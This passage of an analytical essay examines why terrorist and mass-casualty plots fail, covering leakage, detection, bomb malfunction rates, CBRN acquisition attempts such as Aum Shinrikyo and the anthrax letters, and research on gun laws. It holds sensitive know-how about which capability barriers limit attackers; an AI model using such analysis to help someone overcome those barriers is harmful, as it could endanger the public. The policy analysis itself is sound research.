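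The share of all plotters who leak is much harder to estimate. The Rockefeller Institute's *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings*, which describes a research project, states that nearly all perpetrators of mass public shootings leak. But the project's report, by Schildkraut and colleagues, covers only shooters who gave warnings, so it can't be used to test the claim. Silva and Greene-Colozzi (2024), in *Assessing Leakage-Based Mass Shooting Prevention*, compare foiled shootings with completed ones, but include only cases with leakage. Their comparison can show which kinds of leak are more likely to prevent an attack, but not how many plotters keep quiet.

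Samples of foiled plots overstate how often plotters leak their plans, because many of those plots were discovered through leaks. Samples of completed attacks understate it for the same reason. Suppose that half of all plotters leak, and that the police catch 80% of those who do and 20% of those who don't. Leakers would then make up 80% of the foiled plots but only 20% of the completed attacks.

A leak also helps only if someone takes it seriously and knows whom to tell. The shop worker who reported the Fort Dix plot almost didn't, because he wasn't sure he had seen a real threat. People make far more threats than plots. *Averting Tragedy*, a study of thwarted mass shootings, cites 151 recorded threats against American schools in September 2021 alone.

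### Why complexity exposes a plot

A more complicated attack usually needs more people, more purchases and more time, and each of these is another chance for someone to notice. If each contact with the outside world has a chance p of leading to a report, and the contacts are independent, the chance that a plot with n contacts stays hidden is:

**(1 − p)^n**

If each contact carries a 5% risk of exposing the plot, a plot with two contacts stays hidden 90% of the time, and a plot with 20 contacts stays hidden 36% of the time. Controls that require sellers to report suspicious purchases raise that risk, so they affect the plot with 20 contacts much more.

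A plotter who needs a year also gives relatives and informants many more opportunities to detect the plot than one who needs a weekend. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, points out that when plots last longer, more of them are under way at any moment. If ten begin each year and each lasts six months, five are in progress on a typical day, but if each lasts two years, 20 are.

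The European data fit this explanation. Nesser quotes a 2016 study by his institute, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which found that single attackers went undetected in 57% of cases and groups in 26%. If there were equal numbers of each kind of plot, single attackers would carry out 69% of the attacks. Group size alone could account for most of the gap. If each member of a group independently had a 57% chance of escaping notice, a pair would stay hidden 32% of the time and a group of three 19%. But groups also tend to attempt more complicated attacks, so it's hard to separate the two effects.

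START found an even larger advantage for lone actors in the United States. "Lone wolves", including possible ones, had some success in 63.2% of their plots. That percentage matches 12 of 19 plots, which would leave 13 successes among the other 102 plots, or 13%.

This comparison is unfair, though, because START's definition of a lone wolf excludes anyone who dealt in person with people he assumed to be fellow jihadists, even if they were undercover agents. A man who plots alone and then confides in an informant therefore doesn't count as a lone wolf, and his failure lowers the other category's success rate. Two-thirds of all 121 plots, or about 81, involved only one person. Even if single plotters had carried out all 25 of the plots that had some success, their success rate would have been at most 31%.

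In apparent contrast, Jensen and colleagues found that plotters with denser networks were more likely to succeed. Their data include many property crimes by small groups of activists, which may partly explain this result. People who all know each other may also keep secrets better than people who have to recruit strangers, and recruiting did make success less likely. Contact with outsiders may expose a group more than its size does.

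The evidence on targets and weapons is more consistent. Plots that used hard-to-get weapons or aimed at well-protected targets were much less likely to succeed. About a quarter of plots against military, government and infrastructure targets succeeded, compared with 46% to 72% of plots against easier targets such as businesses, schools and religious institutions.

Attack data therefore make would-be attackers look less ambitious than they are. Only three of the 173 mass attacks in the Secret Service's data involved explosives, compared with almost half of the jihadist plots in START's data. The two studies cover different kinds of people, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of policing.

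### Plots that police helped to create

Undercover operations make all of these figures harder to trust. An informant may encourage someone who would otherwise only have talked, suggest a target, and offer a weapon the suspect could not have found. The arrest then counts as a foiled plot. According to *American Jihadi Terrorism*, the FBI regards such cases as counterterrorism successes, while civil liberties groups argue that people who plan attacks with informants may be quite unlike real terrorists.

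Court records partly support the critics. Dahl cites an analysis of people US authorities identified as international terrorists in the five years after the 2001 attacks. Only about one in five cases led to a conviction, and most of those convicted received no jail time. But many terrorism cases never involve a specific plot, so the low conviction rate doesn't mean that four-fifths of the foiled plots were imaginary. Dahl's own list excludes people charged only with supporting a terrorist organisation, unless they directly helped to plan violence.

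A conviction doesn't prove that a plot would have led to an attack. Five of the Fort Dix group were convicted of conspiring to kill soldiers, and the men had trained together before any informant arrived. But they were arrested when two of them tried to buy machine guns from an informant, so nobody knows whether they would have found such guns elsewhere. RAND's researchers kept a separate category for suspects who turned out not to be planning an attack, but never put anyone who accepted a plea bargain in it. An innocent person who pleaded guilty to avoid a longer sentence would still count as a plotter.

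Stings also distort the evidence about complexity. When an undercover officer gives a suspect a fake bomb, the case is counted as a foiled bombing, even though the suspect may have had no idea how to make a bomb. If officers offer bombs more often than guns, bombings will look easier to foil than shootings even if they aren't. The number of bomb plots is therefore a poor guide to how many people can build a bomb, though it is still some evidence of how many would use one.

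### Plots that nobody counted

Plots that leave no record create the opposite bias. Someone who buys a weapon, chooses a target and then loses his nerve has no reason to tell anyone. Dahl found only nine plots that the plotters had called off, and noted that such cases rarely become known. One of the nine involved a man who was supposed to blow up an airliner at the same time as the "shoe bomber" Richard Reid in 2001. He backed out, and British police arrested him later. Intelligence agencies also keep some foiled plots secret to protect their sources.

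Almost every launched attack becomes public, so missing plots can only make the true attrition higher than the recorded figure. Plots that police created make it lower. START's 121 cases show how far each could move the result:

| Assumption | Plots never launched successfully | All plots | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the recorded figures as they are | 90 | 121 | 74% |
| Police created a third of the foiled plots | 60 | 91 | 66% |
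| Police created two-thirds of the foiled plots | 30 | 61 | 49% |
| One unrecorded plot for every recorded one | 211 | 242 | 87% |

The calculation groups the six plots that failed entirely with those that went ahead, although some of the six may have ended before any attempt. Even under these very different assumptions, between half and seven-eighths of the plots are stopped or fail. If both biases are present, they partly cancel out.

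If police created many of the foiled plots, ending all police work against terrorism would add fewer attacks than the recorded figures suggest. Unrecorded plots that people abandoned on their own would not add any, since nobody was stopping them. Only plots that an agency foiled in secret would make policing more important than the recorded figures suggest.

Correcting for either bias would still leave motivation rare. Even if 90% of the people who began preparing never attacked, Jenkins's 25 jihadist attackers would imply 250 plotters, or one in 240 of the American sympathisers he estimated. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), the most recent American count, found 74 violent attacks or plots with extremist links in 2025, involving 92 people. That is about 0.2 attacks or plots per million residents, and not all of them were meant to kill several people.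 If the researchers had missed nine out of ten plots, the rate would still be about two per million.

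## Why technically ambitious attacks usually fail

Bombs that reach their target are better evidence about attackers' skill than foiled plots are, and in Western countries many of these bombs fail. The case that a lack of capability limits the deadliest kinds of attack rests on these failures and on terrorists' poor record with chemical and biological weapons.

### Homemade bombs

*Investigating Terrorist Use of Improvised Explosive Devices in the United States* (Benda and Doctor, 2025) covers 110 federal cases from 2009 to 2024 in which prosecutors charged someone with plotting or carrying out a bombing for a terrorist cause. The authorities foiled 80% of the plots, about 11% succeeded, and about 9% failed for technical or operational reasons. Of the roughly 22 bombers who got as far as an attempt, about ten (45%) failed. Jensen and colleagues found that 23% of launched mass-casualty attacks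 with any weapon failed, which suggests that bombs fail about twice as often as weapons in general.

The 45% is probably too high, because prosecutors can't charge suicide bombers who die in their attacks, and most of those bombers had a bomb that worked. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with Benda and Doctor's description of these bombs as relatively simple to make. In 38 of the 110 cases, the plotters had obtained materials but had not got far enough for the court records to show how they meant to use a bomb.

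In *The Use of Explosive Devices in Attacks on Public Surface Transportation*, Jenkins and Butterworth (2023) counted the bombs that attackers used against trains, buses and stations between 2004 and 2021. This larger set of cases allows a comparison between countries.

| Outcome | Bombs in economically advanced countries | Bombs in less-developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Went off as planned | 45 (37.5%) | 1,819 (76.0%) |
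| Found first | 53 (44.2%) | 488 (20.4%) |
| Malfunctioned | 20 (16.7%) | 84 (3.5%) |
| Unknown | 2 (1.7%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Among bombs that nobody found before they were due to go off, 31% malfunctioned in the richer countries and 4% in the poorer ones. The 31% figure may be too low, because people usually find a bomb that fails to go off, and the record may then count it as found rather than as a malfunction.

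Jenkins and Butterworth point out that most bombers in richer countries act alone and only once, so they rely on the skill they already have and never learn from a failure. Insurgents in poorer countries get far more practice. But explosives are also easier to obtain in those countries, so skill doesn't entirely explain the gap between the two groups.

Lack of skill only modestly limited attackers who managed to plant a bomb in a richer country. Of the 65 bombs there that nobody found first and whose outcome is known, 45 worked, so perfect workmanship could have produced at most 1.4 times as many working bombs. Skill probably matters more earlier, when people give up on a bomb or choose an easier weapon. Only 17% of attacks on transport in richer countries involved explosives, compared with 62% in poorer ones.

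Bombs killed 265 people in the richer countries, 243 of them in two attacks, on Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005. The other 103 bombs killed 22 people in total. Two weeks after the London attack, which killed 52 people, four other men tried to repeat it, but all their bombs failed.

Anders Behring Breivik, who carried out the 2011 attacks in Norway, spent about eleven weeks on a rented farm building the car bomb that killed eight people. His shooting on Utøya killed 69 in a little over an hour. He told the court in 2012 that he had first planned several bombs, but building them was much harder than he expected, so he settled for one bomb and a shooting. His lack of skill limited the bombing but pushed him towards shooting, which killed more people.

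These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference between the two methods. Breivik also needed time to get his guns and practise at a pistol club. His bomb worked, and it killed few people partly because it went off on a Friday afternoon in the holiday season, when the government offices were half empty.

### Obtaining a chemical or biological weapon

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons demand more specialised skills than most bombs. Righetti cites a University of Maryland database of 581 attempts by non-state actors to obtain one, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. Individuals succeeded in 21 of 82 attempts (26%). When they sought a biological agent, they succeeded in 10 of 48 (21%). Other non-state actors obtained biological agents at a similar rate, in 16 of 82 attempts (20%), which brings the total to 26 of 130.

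| Who tried | Biological agents | Other CBRN agents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 10 of 48 (21%) | 11 of 34 (32%) | 21 of 82 (26%) |
| Everyone else | 16 of 82 (20%) | 226 of 417 (54%) | 242 of 499 (48%) |

Individuals seeking chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons succeeded much less often than everyone else, most of whom were presumably groups. With biological agents there was no visible difference. One possible reason is that biological work depends on a particular skill, and adding people doesn't help if none of them has it. Another is that some of the individuals worked in laboratories and already had access. The numbers are small, so even allowing only for chance, the true success rate for individuals seeking biological agents could be anywhere from about 12% to 34%.

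If 21% of these individuals obtain an agent, help with obtaining one could multiply the number who do by at most 4.8. But Righetti warns that such databases probably miss many failed attempts, because successes are easier to observe. If the true share were 5%, help could multiply the number by up to 20.

None of these figures measures attacks. Someone can possess a toxic substance without having enough of it to kill many people, or a working way to expose them to it. Peter Bergen, a journalist who has covered al-Qaeda for decades, gives several examples in CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal. Militants in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025 tried to make the poison ricin or had the raw material for it, but none of them used it on anyone. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq used chlorine in a series of bombs in 2006 and 2007. The CIA officer who ran operations against the bombers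 told Bergen that the blasts were causing all the deaths.

W. Seth Carus, who compiled case histories of the illicit use of biological agents in the 20th century, found 14 cases of terrorists who were interested in a biological weapon. In eight of the cases (57%), they obtained an agent, a share Righetti considers too high for the reason given earlier. Obtaining an agent seldom led to deaths. In 1984 a cult in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, and about 750 people fell ill but nobody died. The cult wanted to keep voters away from a local election, so the lack of deaths doesn't show that it tried to kill people and failed.

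### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the most important case because it had almost everything that other groups lacked. The cult had tens of thousands of followers, recruited graduates from Japan's best universities, and collected hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Righetti cites estimates that it spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, while South Africa spent $30 million on its biological weapons programme and Iraq spent $80 million on its own. The cult's spending was therefore comparable to that of some state weapons programmes.

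*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs how the cult spent the money. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the first edition drew on extensive interviews with key members, some of them on death row. They knew the programme from the inside, but they were describing events from more than a decade earlier, and some had reason to play down their own part.

The cult's biological work failed. It tried to produce a bacterial toxin and then anthrax, and released material in and around Tokyo several times, but nobody is known to have died. Its production equipment was probably not clean enough, and its anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines. Danzig and colleagues think the staff tried to make the strain dangerous but lacked the practical experience to carry out the laboratory procedure. A skilled researcher had needed six months of practice in a leading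 laboratory to learn it.

Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated setbacks did not dissuade the cult from pursuing biological weapons. But it had more success with chemistry. When Danzig presented the study, he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

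*Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) describes how the cult released the nerve agent sarin three times within a year. In March 1994 the cult tried to assassinate the leader of a rival sect, but its equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the operators. In June it killed seven people in Matsumoto. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500.

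The two attacks that killed anyone therefore cost about $3 million per death, counting everything Aum spent on such weapons. Al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 in today's money on the attacks of 11 September 2001, or about $300 per death. The comparison is rough, since much of Aum's money went on buildings and on biological work that killed nobody, but the two figures differ by a factor of 10,000. Al-Qaeda's plot needed people who could fly an airliner and a lot of organisation, but nobody had to make a new weapon.

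Aum might have killed many more people in the subway attack if it had had more time to prepare. The cult expected a police raid in March 1995, so it made the sarin hurriedly and in impure form. Detection therefore partly explains the low death toll, even though the police had not yet arrested anyone.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

In the weeks after the 11 September attacks, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at a US government laboratory, had sent the letters and acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

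If the FBI was right, the attacker was an expert who had spent decades working with the organism, and his employer gave him the laboratory and the material. According to Bleek, the letters and Aum's programme are the only two known efforts of their kind by non-state actors. Of the two, only the letters killed anyone, although Aum had far more money and people.

In CTC Sentinel, Bergen compares Ivins with Omar Mateen, who shot 49 people dead in an Orlando nightclub in 2016 without any training from a terrorist group. Mateen killed about ten times as many people as Ivins, who was one of the country's leading experts on biological weapons.

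Ivins may not have been trying to kill many people, so this comparison doesn't show that biological weapons are weak. Some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, and others said they contained anthrax. An attacker who wanted as many deaths as possible would be very unlikely to warn his victims. The FBI thought that Ivins wanted to revive support for his vaccine research, and a scare would have done that just as well without many deaths.

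### Why instructions are not enough

Published instructions are incomplete. Scientists sometimes withhold methods. Kathleen Vogel, who studies biological weapons programmes, found that even Soviet laboratories concealed parts of their anthrax work from one another. Authors also skip steps that they expect their readers to know. Nobody can fully write down tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain only by practice. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't explain how.

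In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a study of past state and terrorist programmes, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes many of their failures to a lack of tacit knowledge. Biological procedures often need adjusting when they move to a new laboratory. A beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out the cause and know what to change, and following the instructions more carefully doesn't help with this.

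Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024) add that bacteria and viruses are alive, so they change and respond to their surroundings, unlike the materials for a nuclear weapon. Developing a weapon from them therefore takes long trial and error. They conclude that skill is a greater barrier than obtaining material. In their view, if biological weapons were easy to develop, more states and terrorist groups would have had satisfactory results.

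That last argument works only if many groups seriously tried. The 130 attempts in the Maryland database suggest that quite a few people have at least been interested, but some of those attempts may have been half-hearted. Aum is the only terrorist group known to have spent years and millions of dollars on the problem, and its failure is weak evidence about what a second such group would achieve.

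A serious objection is that most of the best-documented failures date from the 1980s and 1990s, and laboratory work has become much easier since then. Righetti notes that ready-made kits now complete some once-elaborate steps in minutes, and that scientists publish videos of procedures that once appeared only in print. He also cites a World Health Organization working group in 2015 and a National Academies panel in 2018, which judged that people with fairly ordinary laboratory skills could recreate some known viruses.

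Ouagrham-Gormley replies that new tools require new skills of their own. This is surely true of some tools, but it can't be true of all of them, or laboratories would have no reason to buy kits. The judgements of the two expert groups concern people who already have laboratory skills, so they are weak evidence about someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Making a virus in a well-run laboratory is also only one part of carrying out an attack.

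The biologists and security specialists whom Righetti interviewed disagreed sharply about how hard it is to make a virus. Some thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to make one outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could learn from online courses. Some had watched new students take months to carry out a procedure under supervision. Others had seen students differ so much in talent that a few learned very quickly. This variation matters if many people try, because only the most able need to succeed.

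He found only one earlier numerical estimate, from a panel of 12 experts. The panel put the chance of making a biological weapon at 0–5% for a novice and 55–75% for a highly skilled person. If they are right, perfect instruction would multiply the number of successful novices by at least 20 and the number of successful specialists by less than two. These figures are opinions rather than measurements, although laboratory trials have since begun to test how much help novices need.

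### Skill, patience, organisation or interest?

Aum had interest and money, and its members kept trying for about five years, but in biology it lacked people with the right practical skills. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had trained as a virologist, but both agents the cult tried to make came from bacteria. Its chemists had more suitable training, and they produced a weapon that killed people.

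The cult's organisation seems to have mattered too. Danzig and colleagues argue that its strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the weapons programmes, but also distorted how members developed and judged them. A religious leader who believes he has special insight is poorly suited to managing scientists who have bad news to report. An outside expert might have told the cult quickly that its anthrax was harmless, but it could not ask one because it had to keep the work secret. Its failure to get this advice reflects both limited capability and the need to hide from the police, and the two are hard to separate.

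Islamic State is a second example of a rich organisation with poor results. At its height, according to Bergen's CTC Sentinel article, the group had about 30,000 fighters, recruits from across the Muslim world, and a population larger than New York City's to tax. It used chlorine dozens of times and made mustard gas, but at much lower concentrations than the armies of the First World War used. Holding territory should have removed most of its problems with secrecy and supplies, so a lack of skill is a more likely explanation. But the group was fighting a war and had plenty of conventional weapons that worked, so it may never have assigned its best people to chemical weapons.

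Many terrorists have been well educated. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that more than half had been to university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. Engineering was the most popular subject. An engineering degree does not replace years of experience growing bacteria, so these men would still have lacked the skills for a biological attack. They could have recruited a microbiologist, but they chose bombs and aircraft instead.

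Lack of interest is the most likely reason that people who already have the skill so rarely attack. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have both a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money to attempt an attack alone. Over the 25 years since the anthrax letters, that comes to 3.75 million person-years. If Ivins was the only attacker among them, the rate is about 0.3 per million a year, compared with 1.25 per million for airline pilots who deliberately crash. Because this estimate rests on a single case, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 1.5. Few of these specialists work with dangerous organisms, so most couldn't simply have done what Ivins did, but it is safe to assume that hardly any of them wanted to.

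Patience is the hardest of the four to judge. Most failed plotters leave no record of how long they would have continued, often because the police arrested them first. Persistence can make up for some lack of skill. If each serious attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. A group that keeps failing for the same reason, as Aum seems to have done in its work on bacteria, doesn't improve its chances this way.

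The reasons differ from case to case. The amateurs with ricin seem to have lacked skill, and arrests cut short at least two of their plots. Aum's biologists lacked skill and good management, while its chemists were short of time. Ivins had the skill and materials but probably didn't want a massacre. Capability appears to be a binding constraint on people without specialist training who want to use a biological weapon, and a weaker one on trained chemists.

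### Predictions of CBRN terrorism

After the sarin attack and the anthrax letters, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a CBRN weapon within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). In a survey that Senator Richard Lugar published in 2005, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack in the next five years at 50%.

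These fears affected policy. Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit, and the Bush administration justified the invasion of Iraq partly by citing the danger that Saddam Hussein would give such weapons to terrorists. According to Bergen, the war then helped bring Saddam's former officials and al-Qaeda members together in the group that used the chlorine bombs.

Whether the Lugar forecast was wrong depends on what counts as an attack. Chlorine bombs were used in 2006 and 2007, within the forecast's five years, so it could be called right if any CBRN attack counts. If the experts meant an attack in which the agent itself killed large numbers of people, none happened. Five years without such an attack is only weak evidence against a 50% forecast. But if the chance had stayed at 50% for every five years, there would have been only a 6% chance of no such attack in the next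 20 years, so the experts' estimate was very probably too high.

Terrorists' stated wishes seem to have been given too much weight, and the difficulty of carrying them out too little. In November 2001, Osama bin Laden claimed to have chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Before the 11 September attacks he had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, who showed him a sketch of a bomb. The journalist Peter Bergen thinks the material al-Qaeda had bought was probably just radioactive waste. Al-Qaeda was interested in such weapons but was nowhere near having one.

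Bergen nevertheless thinks that advances in AI and synthetic biology could make the old fears realistic. He finds the current warnings more credible because they come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. That is a weak reason, since people who build a technology can misjudge it, and the earlier forecasts came from experts too. Still, past exaggeration doesn't show that the danger is small now. If terrorists failed mainly because they lacked skill, their past failures are a good guide to the future only while that skill stays hard to acquire.

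## What happens when weapons and materials are harder to get

Most attackers in the American studies got their weapons with little trouble, but making weapons harder to get could still prevent many attacks. Governments have restricted guns and explosives ingredients and screened airport passengers, and each measure is a rough test of whether a lack of access can stop people. If it can, the number of attacks should fall after a restriction. If attackers switch to another method instead, the number will barely change, but deaths may fall or rise depending on the method.

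### American gun laws

American states have different gun laws and change them at different times, so researchers can compare shootings with and without a given law. RAND has reviewed this research for a decade. *The Science of Gun Policy* (RAND, 2026), the fifth and last scheduled edition of that review, draws on 207 studies and covers 18 types of policy. It rates the evidence for each effect as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive. "Limited" means roughly that at least one sound study found an effect and no equally sound study contradicted it.

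RAND found limited evidence that bans on high-capacity magazines reduce the number of mass shootings and the deaths in them, and inconclusive evidence about bans on assault weapons. *Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban* (2026), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, quotes both ratings. Napoletano's *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (2026) also reports a "limited" rating for laws that require a permit to buy a gun. The magazine rating is fairly new. According to RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), it was raised to "limited" only in the previous round of upgrades.

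NRA-ILA concludes from the review that such bans have no demonstrated effect on violent crime. That is a fair reading of the ratings for homicide in general, but the rating for magazine bans and mass shootings suggests an effect. RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science* also warns that a shortage of evidence doesn't mean a policy has no effect.

*The Effect of Large-Capacity Magazine Bans on High-Fatality Mass Shootings, 1990–2017* (Klarevas, Conner and Hemenway, 2019), the best-known study of magazines, compared states and years with and without a ban on magazines that hold more than ten rounds. It covered 69 shootings in which at least six victims died. There were 11.7 such shootings per billion residents a year without a ban and 5.1 with one. Attackers who used large magazines killed an average of 11.8 people, compared with 7.3 for those who didn't. The researchers then adjusted for population,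 income, unemployment, imprisonment and several other differences between states.

Webster, McCourt and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence concerning the regulation of firearms design, sale, and carrying*, object that this analysis ignored every other kind of gun law. Their study tested several laws together, using state counts of fatal mass shootings from 1984 to 2017. Magazine bans and handgun licensing were both associated with significantly fewer shootings. Assault weapon bans, looser rules on carrying concealed guns, and background checks without licensing showed no clear association. Webster (2022) estimated that licensing was associated with 54% fewer shootings.

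Michael Siegel and colleagues tested whether eight types of state law were associated with the number of mass shootings and, separately, with the number of victims in each. Their study, described in Boston University's *Mass shootings* (2020), covered public shootings between 1976 and 2018 that killed at least four people. Permit laws were associated with fewer shootings, and magazine bans with fewer victims per shooting. A Rockefeller Institute policy brief (2021) also separates the number of shootings from the harm each one does.

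| Study | Law | Outcome | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarevas and colleagues | Magazine bans, federal and state | Odds that a state has a shooting with six or more killed in a given year | 72% lower | 34% to 88% lower |
| Klarevas and colleagues | Magazine bans, state only | The same | 72% lower | 95% lower to 53% higher |
| Klarevas and colleagues | Magazine bans, federal and state | Deaths in such shootings | 97% fewer | 80% to 99.7% fewer |
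| Siegel and colleagues | Permits to buy a gun | Odds of a public shooting with four or more killed | 60% lower | 32% to 76% lower |
| Siegel and colleagues | Magazine bans | Deaths when a shooting happens | 38% fewer | 12% to 57% fewer |

The percentages for Klarevas and colleagues are converted from their published coefficients. The 97% figure is hard to believe. Without adjustment, the death rate in places with a ban was about a third of the rate elsewhere, which is already a large gap, and a limit on magazines is unlikely to prevent nearly every death. The researchers warn that they may have overestimated the effect because there were so few events.

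The licensing estimates also look high. Webster and colleagues cite a finding that 46% of fatal mass shootings between 2014 and 2017 were committed by people who were legally barred, or probably barred, from having a gun. If licensing worked only by turning these people away, it could prevent at most 46% of the shootings. It may do more than that, because applicants usually must apply to the police in person and give fingerprints, and some states also require safety training or let officials refuse someone who seems dangerous. Still, a true effect nearer the bottom of Siegel's interval would be easier to explain than 60%.

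The results for permits suggest that some attackers, but not all, find the means to kill despite legal obstacles. James Alan Fox, one of Siegel's co-authors, wrote in 2012 that mass killers will find the means whatever the law, and NRA-ILA still quotes him.

### How far the magazine evidence goes

In Klarevas and colleagues' data, the rate of shootings without large magazines was about the same in states with a ban (2.0 per billion residents a year) as in states without one (1.9), although there were only eight such shootings on each side. This suggests that states with bans were not simply more peaceful, because they should then have had fewer of these shootings too. The whole difference between the two groups came from shootings with large magazines and a few in which the magazine was unknown.

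The lower count may partly reflect attacks that still happened but killed fewer people. The list includes only attacks that killed at least six, so a gunman who kills five people instead of eight isn't counted. A law that only made attacks less deadly would therefore appear to prevent some of them. Klarevas and colleagues expected some of this effect, and their data can't separate it from real prevention.

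The timing of the federal ban is another problem. The ban lasted from September 1994 to September 2004, and 12 of the 20 shootings under any ban occurred in that period. But the list has no shootings between December 1993 and April 1999, a gap that began nine months before the ban. There were 2.3 shootings a year from 1990 to 1993, and 2.2 a year from April 1999 until the ban expired. The ban also let people keep magazines they already owned, which makes an immediate effect less plausible. After the ban expired, however, the rate rose to 3.6 a year.

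Other studies of the federal ban disagree. Webster and colleagues describe two of them. One found no link between the ban and the number of fatal mass shootings. It used an FBI file that caps each incident at 11 victims, so other researchers who relied on the file counted the Virginia Tech shooting as three incidents. The other found that fatal mass shootings were 70% less likely during the ban, but it used only 51 cases because it left out any shooting that did not appear in all three of its databases. *Impact of Firearm Surveillance on Gun Control Policy* linked the ban to fewer shootings, deaths and injuries, but could not determine whether the weapons ban or the magazine ban was responsible.

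Supporters of magazine limits usually argue that a pause to reload gives people a chance to flee or fight back. Kleck (2016), in *Large-Capacity Magazines and the Casualty Counts in Mass Shootings*, looked for such moments in news accounts of 23 shootings with large magazines and more than six casualties. He found only one in which bystanders may have stopped the gunman while he was reloading. This is a good reason to doubt that bystanders often end attacks, but it provides little evidence about how many people escape during a pause, because news reports would rarely record that. It also can't show what would have happened with smaller magazines, since every attacker in the sample had a large one.

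Some evidence from Canada suggests that restrictions don't reduce mass homicide. *Mass homicide by firearm in Canada* examined laws on background checks, licensing, waiting periods, weapon types and magazine size between 1974 and 2020. After most of these laws, neither the number of mass homicides nor the number of deaths changed detectably. After a set of rules in the 1980s, however, mass homicides with guns increased relative to those by other methods. Canada has about a ninth as many people as the United States and far fewer of these attacks, so the study could easily have missed the effect of a useful law.

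### Why rare events leave the intervals so wide

A simple calculation shows how little 69 shootings can establish. If *a* shootings happen under a law and *b* happen without it, chance alone puts the ratio of the two rates within this factor of the truth, 95% of the time:

**e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))**

The rate of shootings was 2.3 times as high without a ban as with one. With only 49 shootings without a ban and 20 under one, chance could make that ratio too high or too low by a factor of about 1.7. The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.9, before allowing for any other difference between the states.

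Suppose a law prevents 20% of these shootings. With data split about evenly between places with and without the law, researchers would need more than 300 shootings to have even a 50% chance of detecting the effect. At 2.5 shootings a year, that would take over a century. If they got a statistically significant result sooner, it would be an overestimate, because only an estimate well above 20% would be significant. Murphy and Morral (2026) add in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* that a significant result can even have the wrong sign.

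States also tend to pass several gun laws in a short time, which makes it hard to tell which one had an effect. Some researchers avoid this problem by counting all of a state's gun laws. Murphy and Morral cite a study in which having about 27 additional laws was associated with a 24% lower rate of mass shootings. But a state that passes 27 gun laws probably differs from other states in other ways, and the result doesn't show which law a legislator should pass.

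The most direct test of access would be to check whether a law reduced the number of guns within reach of likely attackers, and whether attacks then fell. Nobody can run this test properly for American states. RAND notes that the federal government stopped collecting regular state data on gun ownership two decades ago, so Klarevas and colleagues had to estimate ownership from the share of suicides that involved a gun. Webster told Michigan Public (2022) that comparing states' laws in this way is "a really hard and, frankly, inexact science".

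### Australia after 1996

Australia made a much larger change. In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within weeks the country's governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, register every gun, and require each owner to have a licence and a good reason for owning a gun. They also bought back and destroyed about 650,000 guns.

The public health researcher Simon Chapman and colleagues counted 13 shootings that killed at least five people in the 18 years up to Port Arthur, and none in the 22 years after it. If the underlying rate had stayed the same for all 40 years, the chance that all 13 would fall in the first 18 is:

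**(18/40)^13 ≈ 1 in 32,000**

The fall was therefore almost certainly not luck. But the calculation rules out only a constant rate, and something other than the law could have lowered the rate. Samara McPhedran and Jeanine Baker pointed out that New Zealand, which kept many of the same weapons legal, also went more than a decade without a mass shooting after 1997. New Zealand has about a fifth of Australia's population, so a decade without one is much less surprising there. That period ended in 2019, when an Australian living in New Zealand killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch with semi-automatic rifles he had bought legally.

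Australia has still had mass shootings since Port Arthur. In 2018 a man shot dead six members of his family in Osmington, and in December 2025 a father and son killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event on Bondi Beach. The father held a gun licence. Even counting these two attacks, mass shootings have been about a tenth as frequent since Port Arthur as they were before.

Little evidence suggests that Australians who would have used guns turned to other methods. Arsonists killed 15 people in a hostel in 2000 and 11 in a nursing home in 2011, but the nurse who started the second fire was trying to hide a drug theft. Australia is the best evidence that restricting guns can reduce mass shootings, but it is a single country that changed many gun laws at once, so we can't tell which of them worked. *Nonfatal Injuries Sustained in Mass Shootings in the US, 2012–2019* cites a review of 130 studies from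 ten countries that links such packages of laws to fewer gun deaths of all kinds.

### Ingredients for explosives

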